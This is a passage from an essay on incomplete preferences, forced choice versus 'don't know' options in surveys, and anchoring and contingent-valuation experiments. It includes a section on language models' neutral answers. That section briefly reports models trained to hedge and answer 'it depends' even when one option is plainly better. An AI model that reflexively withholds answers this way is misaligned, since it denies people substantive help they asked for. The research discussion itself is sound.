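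Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, designed their payments to avoid this. They recruited 639 people online to compare gambles on whether the Merriam-Webster dictionary's word of the day would be a verb three days later. One gamble paid $14 if it wasn't a verb and $2 if it was. Another paid $9 or $11. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or say that they didn't know how they ranked them. They knew that an algorithm would estimate their preferences from these answers, leaving out every "don't know", and then pick a gamble for them. This gave them a reason to answer when they had a preference and to opt out when they didn't. Each person made 50 comparisons this way and the same 50 as forced choices, in random order.

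In this experiment, 39% of participants said "don't know" at least once. Those participants gave that answer in 3.3 of the 50 comparisons on average, and it made up about 3% of all participants' answers.

Several results suggest that participants distinguished "don't know" from "exactly the same". When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and less than 1% said "don't know". Participants also tended to report ties between gambles with similar payments and "don't know" between gambles with very different ones. We would expect this pattern if incomparability comes from having to trade a large gain on one criterion against a large loss on another.

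The experiment also tested whether the incompleteness came from imprecise beliefs or imprecise tastes. Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% used "don't know", compared with 36% of those who were sure. When the experimenters gave about 300 new participants the exact probability, 37% used "don't know". Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that imprecise tastes, as in Aumann's theory, explain more of the incompleteness than imprecise beliefs, as in Bewley's.

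People can also answer "don't know" because the question is unclear. In another version, 200 new participants saw symbols in place of some of the payments and were told only that each symbol stood for an amount between $0 and $20. For a pair of gambles that differed only in which unknown amount they paid, 36% said "don't know". For two pairs with deliberately tangled formulas, about half did. Overall, 76% of these participants answered "don't know" at least once. People may therefore opt out because a comparison has no clear content or because they don't rank the options, and we can't tell which from a count of opt-outs.

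Nielsen and Rigotti report a much higher figure when they include indirect evidence. In 14% of cases where people had stated a strict preference, they picked the other gamble when forced to choose. Of all participants, 95% reversed a preference this way at least once, and 98% either did so or said "don't know". The reversals were also concentrated in the questions where other people said "don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of questions.

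The 98% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each person stated a strict preference in roughly 45 comparisons between different gambles. If people with complete preferences made independent slips 14% of the time, more than 99% of them would reverse at least one answer. The correlations are more informative, but people could be more prone to both slips and doubts when gambles are nearly equal. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't separate incompleteness from random variation in choice. The 39% figure depends less on interpretation, though it misses people who don't realise they lack a ranking.

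Forced choices were also less consistent. Violations of transitivity made up 4.0% of forced choices but only 1.7% of strict preferences when people could opt out. Under forced choice, 29% of the violations involved a pair that the person had elsewhere marked as equal or "don't know", compared with 22% of the transitive comparisons, so missing rankings and ties explain only part of the inconsistency. Nielsen and Rigotti expect forced choices to approximate people's tastes fairly well in experiments as simple as theirs, because incompleteness was uncommon there.

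Costa-Gomes and colleagues asked students at the University of St Andrews to choose from each of the 26 possible menus of two to five headsets, drawn from a set of five. One group had to choose every time. The other could answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost 50 pence or £1 if that menu later counted for payment. Changing an earlier choice cost £4 or £6. About 35% of the second group deferred at least once, and those students deferred on nearly half of the menus.

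In the two experiments combined, 57% of the people who had to choose had no cycles in their choices, compared with 71% of those who could defer. This gap can overstate how much inconsistency forcing causes, because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of simulated random choosers who passed the same test. After that correction, the figures were 57% and 61%. In a further experiment with lotteries, they found no significant overall difference between the groups.

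Their personality questionnaire gives better evidence that indecision matters. They compared the third of participants who described themselves as most indecisive with the third who described themselves as least indecisive:

| Share with no cycles | Had to choose | Could defer |
|---|---|---|
| Least indecisive | 70% | 72% |
| Most indecisive | 47% | 78% |

The option to defer made little difference to decisive people and a large difference to indecisive ones, although these figures aren't corrected for fewer choices either. For about 80% of those who deferred, a complete ranking fitted worse than a model in which people choose an option only when it beats all the others, and otherwise defer. That model fitted 30% of them perfectly.

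Among people who had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice also fell by about 5% with each menu. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that people learned their preferences by introspection. Another possibility is that people settled on a way to extend an incomplete ranking into a complete one, as Szpilrajn's theorem allows. Their choices alone wouldn't distinguish these explanations.

In 2019, Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl tested a different opt-out, letting a random device decide. As Costa-Gomes and colleagues report, people could choose a lottery with known odds, choose a bet with unknown odds, or leave the decision to the device. Half of them used the device more than once, in a pattern that models of complete preferences under ambiguity can't explain. In a later experiment, half of the people who repeatedly used the device would never pay a small amount for it, which fits incomplete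 preferences. About a third were always willing to pay, which suggests they wanted the randomness itself.

Gerasimou (2021) studied ties directly in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*. In the study, 138 people saw 50 menus of gift-card pairs and could choose as many items from each as they liked. If they chose everything, they received a random item. If they chose only some, they could later pick one of those without penalty, but switching to an item they had rejected cost them money. People chose both items from two-item menus 16% of the time.

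For 100 of the 138 people, a complete ranking with ties fit at least 35 of their 50 choices, and for 83% of those 100 the best-fitting ranking included at least one tie. But participants couldn't answer "I can't rank these", and someone who can't rank two gift cards may choose both, just as someone indifferent between them might. Gerasimou fits only complete rankings, so some of the ties he finds could be pairs that people couldn't rank. The small improvement test would distinguish those pairs from real ties.

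Estimates of how many people have incomplete preferences vary widely with the method. In the studies that Nielsen and Rigotti review, about 10% of people chose "I do not know" when that answer meant the experimenter would decide for them. When people had to give a best estimate but could also mark it as unsure, 87% did so at least once. In each of these designs, some people declined to rank options that they would have had to rank in a forced choice.

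An opt-out may also make surveys more efficient. Flanigan and Si simulated respondents with conflicting priorities and tried to learn those priorities from their answers. When the respondents resolved conflicts in ways the learning method didn't account for, such as always following one priority or answering at random, forced choices led to large errors on some measures and modest ones on others. Letting respondents report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed, because such a report shows that the considerations on each side are close or in conflict. The simulated respondents reported indecision as designed, but people may do so less reliably.

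### Language models and neutral answers

In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues took 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and asked 24 language models which of each pair should have priority. They then gave the models 3,000 moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and inferred a second ranking of the values from their choices. The models had to pick a side in the forced version, but in the other version they could also answer that the two were equal, or that it depended or they couldn't decide.

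When the models could give these neutral answers to questions about the values in general, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. On the dilemmas, the rate varied more by model family. Llama models still chose an action most of the time, while some small Mistral models almost always gave neutral answers.

Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers, ranked the values from what was left, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones:

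| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely (about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher for most models (about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The improvement in the middle row supports the view that forced answers mix real priorities with arbitrary ones. When a model could decline the comparisons it had no firm answer to, its remaining answers better matched its choices in the dilemmas. The fall in the last row is harder to interpret. Mahajan and colleagues attribute it to there being too few decisive answers left to give a stable ranking, so the correlation could be low even if those answers reflect real priorities.

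The neutral answers are ambiguous. "Privacy or truthfulness?" has no clear content until someone describes a case, so "it depends" may be the best answer even for a respondent that ranks the two values in every particular case. The neutral option also combines "it depends" with "I cannot decide." The dilemmas describe specific cases, so neutral answers to them are better evidence of a missing ranking, but Mahajan and colleagues didn't test whether slightly improving one of the actions changed the answer.

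Buchanan and Foster found near-perfect completeness for most models, which seems to be the opposite result, but their index measures only whether a model picks something on the menu. Some models with high completeness scores treated two identical portfolios very differently depending on their position, and this bias was severe in Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B. By contrast, 93% of the people in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment ranked a gamble equal to itself when the form included that option.

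We can see how models fill in missing rankings when we know exactly which rankings are missing. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, described the preferences of imaginary agents to four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked questions, only some of which could be answered from the descriptions. The models did much worse on the questions that couldn't be answered, and in several settings they almost never recognised that the information was insufficient.

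Suppose an agent ranks four items in the order a, b, c, d, and we ask whether it prefers the bundle {a, d} to {b, c}. The ranking doesn't settle this, because the first bundle has both the best item and the worst. Hosseini and colleagues put questions of this type to four models. On almost every one, all four chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it had one item and the other bundle had twenty. They usually didn't mention that they had made an assumption. When the models were allowed to write programs to find the answer, the programs applied the same rule, and none of the answers to these questions was correct.

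These models preferred the bundle with the best item and broke ties by comparing the next best. This rule extends a partial ranking to a complete one, which Szpilrajn's theorem shows is possible. The results show that a model can give regular, confident answers even when the preferences it is asked about don't determine an answer. The questions concerned other agents, so the results don't show that the models lack preferences of their own.

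Letting models answer "not enough information" helped on some tasks and caused new errors on others. When the models had to work out whether a chain of stated preferences linked two items, Gemini 2.5 Pro became better at identifying cases with no chain. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 started giving the new answer even when there was a chain, so a model's neutral answer can be as wrong as a decisive one.

### Why people and models opt out

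Supporters of forced choice can accept that some preferences are incomplete and still object to opt-outs. They mainly worry that an opt-out makes it easy for respondents to avoid thinking. A resident who would have found a preference after a minute's thought may tick "can't say" after two seconds.

The experimental support for this worry is mixed. In Nielsen and Rigotti's study, "don't know" was the slowest answer, averaging 10.5 seconds against 8.8 for a strict preference, although the difference was just short of statistical significance. We would expect people saving effort to answer faster. Of the people who never answered "don't know", fewer than 1% said it was because they distrusted the algorithm.

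In the headset study's first experiment, some menus contained only one headset, yet 58 people who could defer did so on at least one of these menus. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis and report that including them doesn't weaken the results. Still, those people paid to avoid a decision that needed no ranking, so a deferral can't by itself establish that options are incomparable.

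Jee and Shaw (2026) argue in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* that developers train language models to hedge on questions of value, and that a forced choice gets past this habit. They asked eight models which of two films they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B", and collected 20,000 answers from each. All eight favoured films that critics admire over box-office successes that critics don't. GPT-5.4 did so 88% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano 70%. If the models had been free to say that taste is subjective, they might have said so every time, which would have hidden a strong and regular tendency.

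This is a good reason to include forced choices when the aim is to find tendencies. But a model with no ranking could answer consistently by following the critics, so consistent answers don't show that the models rank the films. Jee and Shaw take no position on whether the models have taste.

A trained habit of neutrality should also appear when one option is plainly better, so the options can't be incomparable. A model that answers "it depends" when asked to choose between saving ten people and saving nine of the same ten isn't expressing a conflict between values. A survey with an opt-out can include some pairs like this and discount the neutral answers of respondents who also opt out of them. Nielsen and Rigotti included pairs in which one gamble paid more than the other whatever the word of the day was, and people chose the better gamble 89% of the time.

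The remaining objection is that people and models often have to choose. The council will spend the money on something, and a model that acts for a client will buy one portfolio or another. Someone who refuses to rank options may also do badly over a series of decisions. Suppose the ornithologist has been promised 41 hectares of marsh. She has no preference between the roof and either 41 or 40 hectares of marsh, so she is willing to exchange the 41 hectares for the roof, and then the roof for 40 hectares. She makes both exchanges and ends up with one hectare less marsh. With complete preferences, she would have turned down one of the exchanges or received something better for it.

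She can avoid the loss without ranking the marsh and the roof if she refuses any exchange that leaves her with something worse than what she has already given up. She must then remember her earlier choices, and her answer to the same question can depend on them. If she has exchanged 41 hectares for the roof, she will refuse to exchange the roof for 40 hectares, although she might have accepted if she had started with the roof. An observer who saw only the refusal would think she preferred the roof.

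We want an answer from the ornithologist because the council has to act, but that doesn't make her answer a ranking. Nielsen and Rigotti argue that choices people make without a preference may be a poor guide to their welfare and to what they will choose later. The council can reasonably count her tick as a vote for the wetland. If the council repairs the cathedral instead, her tick gives it no reason to think she would have been better off with the wetland.

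## The view that people without a preference make one up when asked

Unlike the ornithologist, the resident who ticked the marsh because he saw a heron had never thought about either project before the form arrived. Many psychologists believe he is the more typical respondent. In their view, he works out a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and the wording of the question affects what comes to mind.

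The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of positions in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991). At one end, people have a settled value for anything a researcher might ask about, and the researcher only has to ask properly. At the other end, people have settled values on a few basic matters and have to work out the rest from those when asked. The more familiar a question is, the closer it falls to the first end.

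In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic drew on experiments with pairs of gambles, in which one gamble offered a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first but set a higher price on the second. If they were consulting a stored ranking, choosing and pricing should give the same order. Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, and that different ways of asking lead them to construct different ones.

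A forced choice can create the preference it was supposed to measure. The ornithologist still has no ranking after she ticks a box, but the man who saw the heron may now have a preference he didn't have before.

### Opinions on laws that don't exist

Researchers can be sure that respondents have no prior view of something that doesn't exist. In a study published in 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues told people in the Cincinnati area, "Some people say that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed," and asked whether they agreed or disagreed. The act was fictitious, but 33% took a side, according to Smith's (1981) review of this research, *Nonattitudes*. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked national samples about two real but extremely obscure pieces of legislation, the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act, and between 26% and 31% gave an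 opinion.

In these surveys, people could still say they had no opinion, although the question didn't mention that option. The council's form would also have collected ticks from the two-thirds who admitted they had no view.

Fewer people give an opinion when the question lets them say they don't have one. When Schuman and Presser ended a version with "or do you not have an opinion on that issue?", the share who took a side fell to about a tenth or less. On real issues, Smith reports that offering "don't know" typically raises the share who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. When HuffPost and the polling company YouGov repeated the Public Affairs Act question online with "unsure" as a listed answer, 15% gave an opinion. Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* describes a British version in which 18% gave an opinion, split evenly. In another HuffPost survey, nearly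 a quarter of Americans took a side on an invented Ukraine Administrative Adjustment Act. These polls differ from Bishop's in more than the answers they offered, but they suggest that an opt-out removes many made-up opinions, though not all.

Some of these answers may come from people who aren't paying attention. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (2025), Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein reanalysed an online experiment on the tendency to agree with whatever a survey says. After they corrected a coding error, this tendency appeared strongest among people with postgraduate degrees, a puzzling result that they present as a warning about low-quality online samples. Someone who clicks "agree" throughout a survey will appear to favour repealing the Public Affairs Act without having formed a view on it.

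### Are made-up answers random?

The political scientist Philip Converse proposed that many people answered questions about real issues at random, while the rest had fixed views. He studied a panel of Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides between interviews, although the overall split barely moved. Answers four years apart also matched about as well as answers two years apart, whereas real changes of mind should have accumulated over time.

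His model can be tested. If people who changed sides between the first two interviews were guessing, their second answers should not help predict their third. For a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the model predicted the correlations almost perfectly. It fitted other questions less well. Later analysts, including Christopher Achen, instead attributed the changing answers to imprecise questions, which a person with a stable attitude may answer differently each time. Smith concludes that there is probably a continuum between having no attitude and having a settled one.

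The answers about invented and obscure laws don't look random either. In Smith's reconstruction, many people seem to have supported programs to curb inflation, guessed from its name that the Monetary Control Act was one, and so supported it. The act actually dealt with bank regulation.

Political cues have a similar effect. In 1995, the *Washington Post* asked about the Public Affairs Act again, this time saying that President Clinton wanted to repeal it. According to Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion*, 43% gave an opinion, with Democrats siding with Clinton and Republicans opposing him. Their answers expressed a real attitude to Clinton, since they couldn't have had one to the act.

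In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) studied how people in Britain answer survey questions about invented issues. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, and the effect was stronger when the survey asked about their interest first. People who knew more about politics were less likely to give one, but this effect was weaker. Sturgis and Smith argue that respondents guess what the question means and answer based on their party loyalties and current political debates, rather than by a "mental coin flip".

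Earlier American surveys had found that less educated people were more likely to answer. In *Educated Don't Knows*, Tom W. Smith reports that this gap disappeared when the question included a "no opinion" option. An opt-out can therefore change who appears in the results as well as how many. In a preregistered American experiment described in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), adding a "don't know" option affected estimates of public opinion.

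These findings make consistency weaker evidence of a prior preference. Someone who thinks the Monetary Control Act fights inflation may support it every time we ask, and his answers may fit with his other opinions. But if we tell him what the act does, he may oppose it, because he never had a view on bank regulation.

*Is Public Opinion an Illusion?* (2007), a reply to a book by Bishop, argues that well-designed questions usually reveal something meaningful about the public's collective preferences, even on obscure issues. This can be true if the question explains enough for people to apply values they already hold, as it might if it describes what an act does rather than only naming it.

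### Prices based on a random number

Surveys on invented laws show that people can answer without a prior view. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tried to show in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that people also do this with ordinary products, and that their answers can still look as though they came from stable preferences.

In one experiment, 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology saw six products, without prices, that retailed for about $70 on average. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, so 34 became $34. They said whether they would buy each product at that price, then stated the most they would pay for it. A random device decided which answer would count for a possible sale. If the second one counted, the sale depended on a randomly drawn price, in a procedure that gave students no reason to overstate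 or understate their maximum.

The social security number served as an anchor, an irrelevant number that people consider before giving their own. Here are the average maximum prices for students with the lowest and highest fifths of the numbers:

| Product | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
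| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Each fifth contained only about 11 students, so the individual averages are imprecise. But the correlation between the number and the price was statistically significant for every product, ranging from 0.32 to 0.52.

The order of the prices was far more stable than the prices themselves. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. A researcher who didn't know about the social security numbers would have seen students paying more for better products, as economic theory predicts.

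### How order can grow from an arbitrary start

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than a single one. Suppose a student would accept any price from $5 to $30 for the average wine, and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If we offer her the average wine for $25, her preferences don't determine whether she buys it, but she has to answer.

Suppose she says yes to buying the average wine for $25. She will then also buy the rare wine at that price, because she knows it is better. Asked for her maximum prices, she will give at least $25 for the average wine and more for the rare one. If she had said no, she might have given $15 and $22 instead. Both sets of answers rank the wines correctly, and a utility function fits either set. Only her first answer was arbitrary, and she made the rest consistent with it.

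On this view, a person might arrive at one of the complete rankings that Szpilrajn's theorem allows by treating each answer as a precedent for the next. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembered all her choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it. Her consistency would show that she had a good memory and wanted to be consistent, not that she had a ranking before the first question.

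One experiment tested this view with an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and which people can sample before they value it. Ninety students heard the noise and considered whether they would listen to it again for an amount made from three digits of their social security number. They then stated the smallest payment they would accept for listening to it for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Students with numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average, and those below it asked for $3.55.

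Some students priced the shortest noise first and others the longest:

| Order of questions | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, but students who started with the shortest noise asked for almost $2 more for each length. Ariely and colleagues explain that students had little idea what to ask for the first noise, whatever its length, so they stayed fairly close to the anchor. They then moved up or down from their first price, depending on whether the next noise was longer or shorter. (The same reasoning may explain why people valuing environmental projects respond more to size when they see several sizes.)

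Another experiment tested whether people might treat an anchor as information about a reasonable price even when, like a social security number, it carries none. Forty-four students considered three anchors, each with a different noise. One group considered 10¢, then 50¢, then 90¢, and the other considered the same amounts in reverse. If students had treated the anchors as information, all three should have counted, and their order shouldn't have mattered. But for the third noise, students who started at 10¢ asked for 45¢ on average, and those who started at 90¢ asked for 63¢. The first anchor affected their answers more than the most recent one, even though it had come with a different noise.

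This explanation can't account for the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found in language models, because the models had no earlier answers to remember. A model could still have learned an arbitrary rule in training, but that would be a different process from building on earlier answers during a survey.

### Whether the anchor changes choices as well as prices

Stevens's scale types suggest a less troubling interpretation of these results. When people rate the loudness of tones with any numbers they like, one person may use numbers ten times larger than another's. We don't conclude that their hearing differs, because only the ratios matter. Likewise, the anchor might only change the unit people use when they express a value in dollars. In a smaller version of the noise experiment, the ratios between prices for different lengths were about the same whatever the anchor.

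Ariely and colleagues reply that dollars are not arbitrary units, because people should know what other small pleasures a dollar will buy. If a student asks for $6 instead of $3 to hear the same noise, she is using a different exchange rate between the noise and everything else she could buy.

Still, their own results suggest limits to the effect. After the noise experiment with 90 students, they asked people to rank the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The anchor had no significant effect on the ranking. After the experiment with three anchors, students chose between 30 seconds of the noise and 30 seconds with a finger in a painfully tight vise. Of those who had started with the low anchor, 72% chose the noise, compared with 64% of those who had started with the high one. The difference was not significant, but with only 44 students, the test could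 easily have missed a moderate effect.

These results matter here because a forced-choice survey asks people to rank and choose. If anchors affect only prices, the council could still learn which project residents prefer, even if it couldn't trust the amounts they say they would pay.

Ariely and colleagues therefore ran an experiment without money. They asked 59 people whether they would rather drink a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar or listen to the noise, for one minute in one group and three minutes in the other. Participants then made a series of choices between the drink, in three sizes, and noises of different lengths. The one-minute group would listen for an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink, and the three-minute group for 162 seconds. Both groups would listen longer to avoid a larger drink. The longer time in the first question roughly doubled how long people would listen to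 avoid the drink, even though they only chose between pairs of options.

An earlier question can also affect whether people want something at all. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, asked students about attending a poetry reading by their professor. One group first considered whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other whether they would attend if they were paid $2. When both groups then learned that the reading was free, 35% of the first group wanted to attend, compared with 8% of the second.

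The students might have inferred from the question whether the reading was likely to be good. In a further experiment, Ariely and colleagues let everyone hear a one-minute sample and printed both questions on the same page, so students could see that the last digit of their social security number decided which one they answered. Still, 49% of those who considered paying would attend for free, compared with 9% of those who considered being paid. The question influenced whether students saw the reading as good or bad. The digit also set the price in the question, but here the size of that price had no effect on how good or bad they thought the reading was.

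### Weaker effects in later experiments

Other economists repeated the anchoring experiments with mixed results. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that anchors had very weak effects on the prices people gave for common goods and no effect for simple lotteries.

In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the noise experiments. The effect they found was much smaller than the original and not statistically significant. The psychologist Uri Simonsohn objected that many of the new participants had asked for very little money, so the low anchor had little room to lower their prices.

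Maniadis and his colleagues also explained why a single surprising result deserves caution. Let π be the probability that an effect is real before anyone tests it, α the chance that a test detects an effect that isn't there, and 1 − β the chance that it detects one that is. After a positive result, the probability that the effect is real is

(1 − β)π / [(1 − β)π + α(1 − π)]

If π is 10%, α is 5% and 1 − β is 80%, a positive result raises the probability to 64%. A second positive result from an independent test of the same quality raises it to 97%, but a negative one lowers it to 27%.

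This argument is weaker against the original anchoring results than those figures suggest, because Ariely and colleagues found the effect in several experiments, often with p-values below 0.001. But the same team ran all of them, so independent tests are still valuable. Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof (2020) asked a large sample of people to consider an obviously random price and then value a bottle of wine, and found no anchoring effect. A meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides (2021) found a moderate effect on average.

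The evidence suggests that random numbers sometimes influence the prices people give, but less reliably than the 2003 experiments implied. It would be a mistake to treat the threefold differences in the table of products as typical. But a weak effect doesn't show that people had a precise value before being asked. A student who would accept any price from $5 to $30 for a bottle of wine might ignore the random number and settle on a price for some other reason.

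### Do people discover their preferences?

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott offered another explanation for unstable answers. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have stable preferences but need practice and incentives to find out what they are. When a task is unfamiliar, they respond impulsively and can make systematic errors. With repeated choices and real consequences, their behaviour comes to reflect their preferences. Eventually they also take account of how other people will choose. On this account, anchoring belongs to the first stage and should fade with practice.

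Discovery and precedent could each explain why choices in Costa-Gomes and colleagues' headset study became more consistent from menu to menu. Comparing groups given different anchors could help distinguish the two explanations. If people are discovering preferences that the anchor didn't affect, the groups should move towards the same prices. If they are constructing preferences around the anchor, the groups can each become consistent while their prices remain different.

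Ariely and colleagues tested this with 132 people, who first considered 10¢, 50¢ or no amount and then priced the noise nine times. They heard it again whenever the randomly drawn price was high enough, so most became more familiar with it. People given the 50¢ anchor asked for an average of 60¢, compared with 40¢ for the 10¢ anchor and 44¢ for no anchor. The gap did not appear to narrow over the nine rounds.

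They then replaced the individual pricing with an auction. Students in groups of six to eight wrote down the payment they would require, and the three lowest bidders heard the noise and each received the fourth-lowest bid. Within each group, bids became more alike over nine rounds, but bids in the groups with a $1 anchor did not move towards those in the groups with a 10¢ anchor. The average payment for each noise was 59¢ with the $1 anchor and 8¢ with the 10¢ anchor.

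The members of each group seem to have been adjusting to each other's bids, which all started from the same anchor. An observer who saw only one group might have thought that its members were discovering what the noise was worth to them. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden gave a similar explanation, which they called the shaping hypothesis, for some results from other repeated auctions, where people's valuations moved towards the market price.

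Plott's supporters can point to markets where people have more experience. In 2015, Jonathan Alevy, Craig Landry and John List published field experiments in which anchors affected some consumers in unfamiliar situations, but they found no evidence of an effect on experienced traders. In a second experiment, anchors had only temporary effects on market prices. Nine rounds of an unpleasant noise may not be enough practice for a stable preference to appear. But supporters need to say in advance how much practice should be enough, because if they can always ask for more, no experiment could count against the hypothesis.

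Experience could also give people a preference they didn't have before. A trader who has bought and sold similar goods for years may ignore a random number because she has already settled on a price, but we can't tell from her stable answers today whether she discovered that price or constructed it long ago.

Even if Plott is right, his hypothesis offers little support for the council's survey. Residents fill in the form once, they have never chosen between a marsh and a cathedral, and a single tick is unlikely to change what the council does. Plott expects people to answer impulsively under these conditions. The council could explain both projects and give residents time to think, which might help the man who saw the heron form a lasting view. But its choice of what to explain would also influence that view, a risk that Fischhoff recognised in any attempt to help people work out their values.

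## The view that respondents answer a different question

A resident can have a firm preference between the wetland and the cathedral and still tick a box that doesn't express it. Suppose she would rather see the cathedral repaired, but ticks the wetland because she thinks the Church should pay for its own roof. She has told the council who she thinks should pay for cathedrals, when it wanted to know which project she valued more. Unlike the man who saw the heron, she didn't make up a preference on the spot, and unlike the ornithologist, she can rank the two projects.

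One badly worded question can cause many respondents to make this kind of error. In a Roper poll, 22% of respondents seemed to say that the Holocaust never happened. The question contained a confusing double negative, as Carson explains in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997). When Roper reworded it and asked again, the figure fell to 1%. Carson, an economist, thinks most strange survey results have a similar cause, because people try to answer whatever they are asked and often don't realise that the researcher is "asking a different question than the one they heard".

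### Birds in oil ponds

Economists have argued about this problem mostly over contingent valuation, a method that asks people what they would pay for something with no market price, such as the survival of birds they will never see. The argument became urgent after March 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The state funded a contingent valuation study, which estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Another estimate put the direct loss from cancelled recreation at $4 million. Carson (2012), who worked on Alaska's study, reports in *Contingent Valuation* that the state showed Exxon the results and the two sides settled for roughly $3 billion.

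Exxon had meanwhile hired researchers to investigate whether such surveys could be trusted. In the best-known of their experiments, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, questioned 1,205 people in two shopping malls. They explained that migratory waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that new rules could make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets. They then asked for the most that each household would agree to pay every year, through higher prices, to prevent the deaths. Each person received one of three versions at random, which differed only in how many birds the nets would save:

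| Birds saved each year | Share of the region's 8.5 million birds, as described | Answers used | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | 281 | $88 | $25 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but answers varied widely within each group, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The standard deviations that Desvousges and colleagues report imply a 95% interval of about −$21 to $37 for the difference between the largest and smallest versions. People might therefore have been willing to pay up to about 50% more for a hundred times as many birds. Economic theory predicts that people who want birds saved will pay something more to save another 198,000, though not necessarily a hundred times as much, since they may value each additional bird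 less.

Some people were clearly answering another question. In pretests, Desvousges and colleagues found that participants often tried to work out what a policy would cost instead of what it was worth to them. In the main survey, 241 people gave either a usable answer of $0 or an answer that the researchers classed as a protest. The 95 protesters said, for example, that their household shouldn't have to pay, or that the oil companies should. People who say this may still care a great deal about the birds. The researchers excluded the protesters, along with people who gave no number or an implausibly large one. In total, they excluded 29% of the sample.

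They could identify the protesters because they had asked for reasons. A forced choice makes this harder, as a companion survey about oil spills shows. Half of that sample named the most they would pay, and the researchers could use only 68% of the answers. The other half said whether they would pay a stated amount, between $10 and $1,000, and the researchers could use 98% of the answers. Those usable answers may include protesters, because a person who thinks the oil companies should pay can say no to $50, which is the same answer a person who doesn't care about oil spills would give. Desvousges and colleagues point out that most surveys of this type don't ask for reasons and so don't identify protesters.

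### Paying for moral satisfaction

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had already suggested an explanation for results like these. He had found that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area, and proposed that they were expressing an ideology instead of an economic value. *Valuing public goods* (Kahneman and Knetsch, 1992) developed this into the claim that people are buying moral satisfaction. A resident who feels good about helping wildlife may get about as much satisfaction from saving 2,000 birds as from saving 200,000.

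Kahneman and Jack Knetsch tested this in a telephone survey. They asked one group how much they would pay to improve environmental services in general, another how much they would pay to prepare for disasters, and a third how much they would pay only for rescue equipment and personnel. The average answers were $136, $152 and $123. But when people in the first group divided up their $136, they assigned only $14 to rescue equipment and personnel. People asked only about rescue work therefore seemed to value it nearly nine times as much.

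Carson replies that much of this is ordinary economics. Someone who has just paid for a large package has less money left and less need for each part of it, so she will pay less for one part than if she were asked about it first. This doesn't explain why the group asked about the environment in general offered no more than the group asked about disasters. Carson answers that the first group had little reason to think "environmental services" included the disaster programme that the interviewers described at length to the second. If so, the two groups valued separate things, although the researchers thought one was part of the other.

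Other evidence fits the idea that people use dollars to express an attitude. *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, a study of 16 threats to health or the environment, found that average payments closely tracked how important people said each threat was. On this interpretation, a resident who offers $25 for the birds is rating the seriousness of the problem, much as she might give it four out of five. Her rating is sincere and may well be stable, but 2,000 birds dying in oil may seem to her as serious a kind of problem as 200,000.

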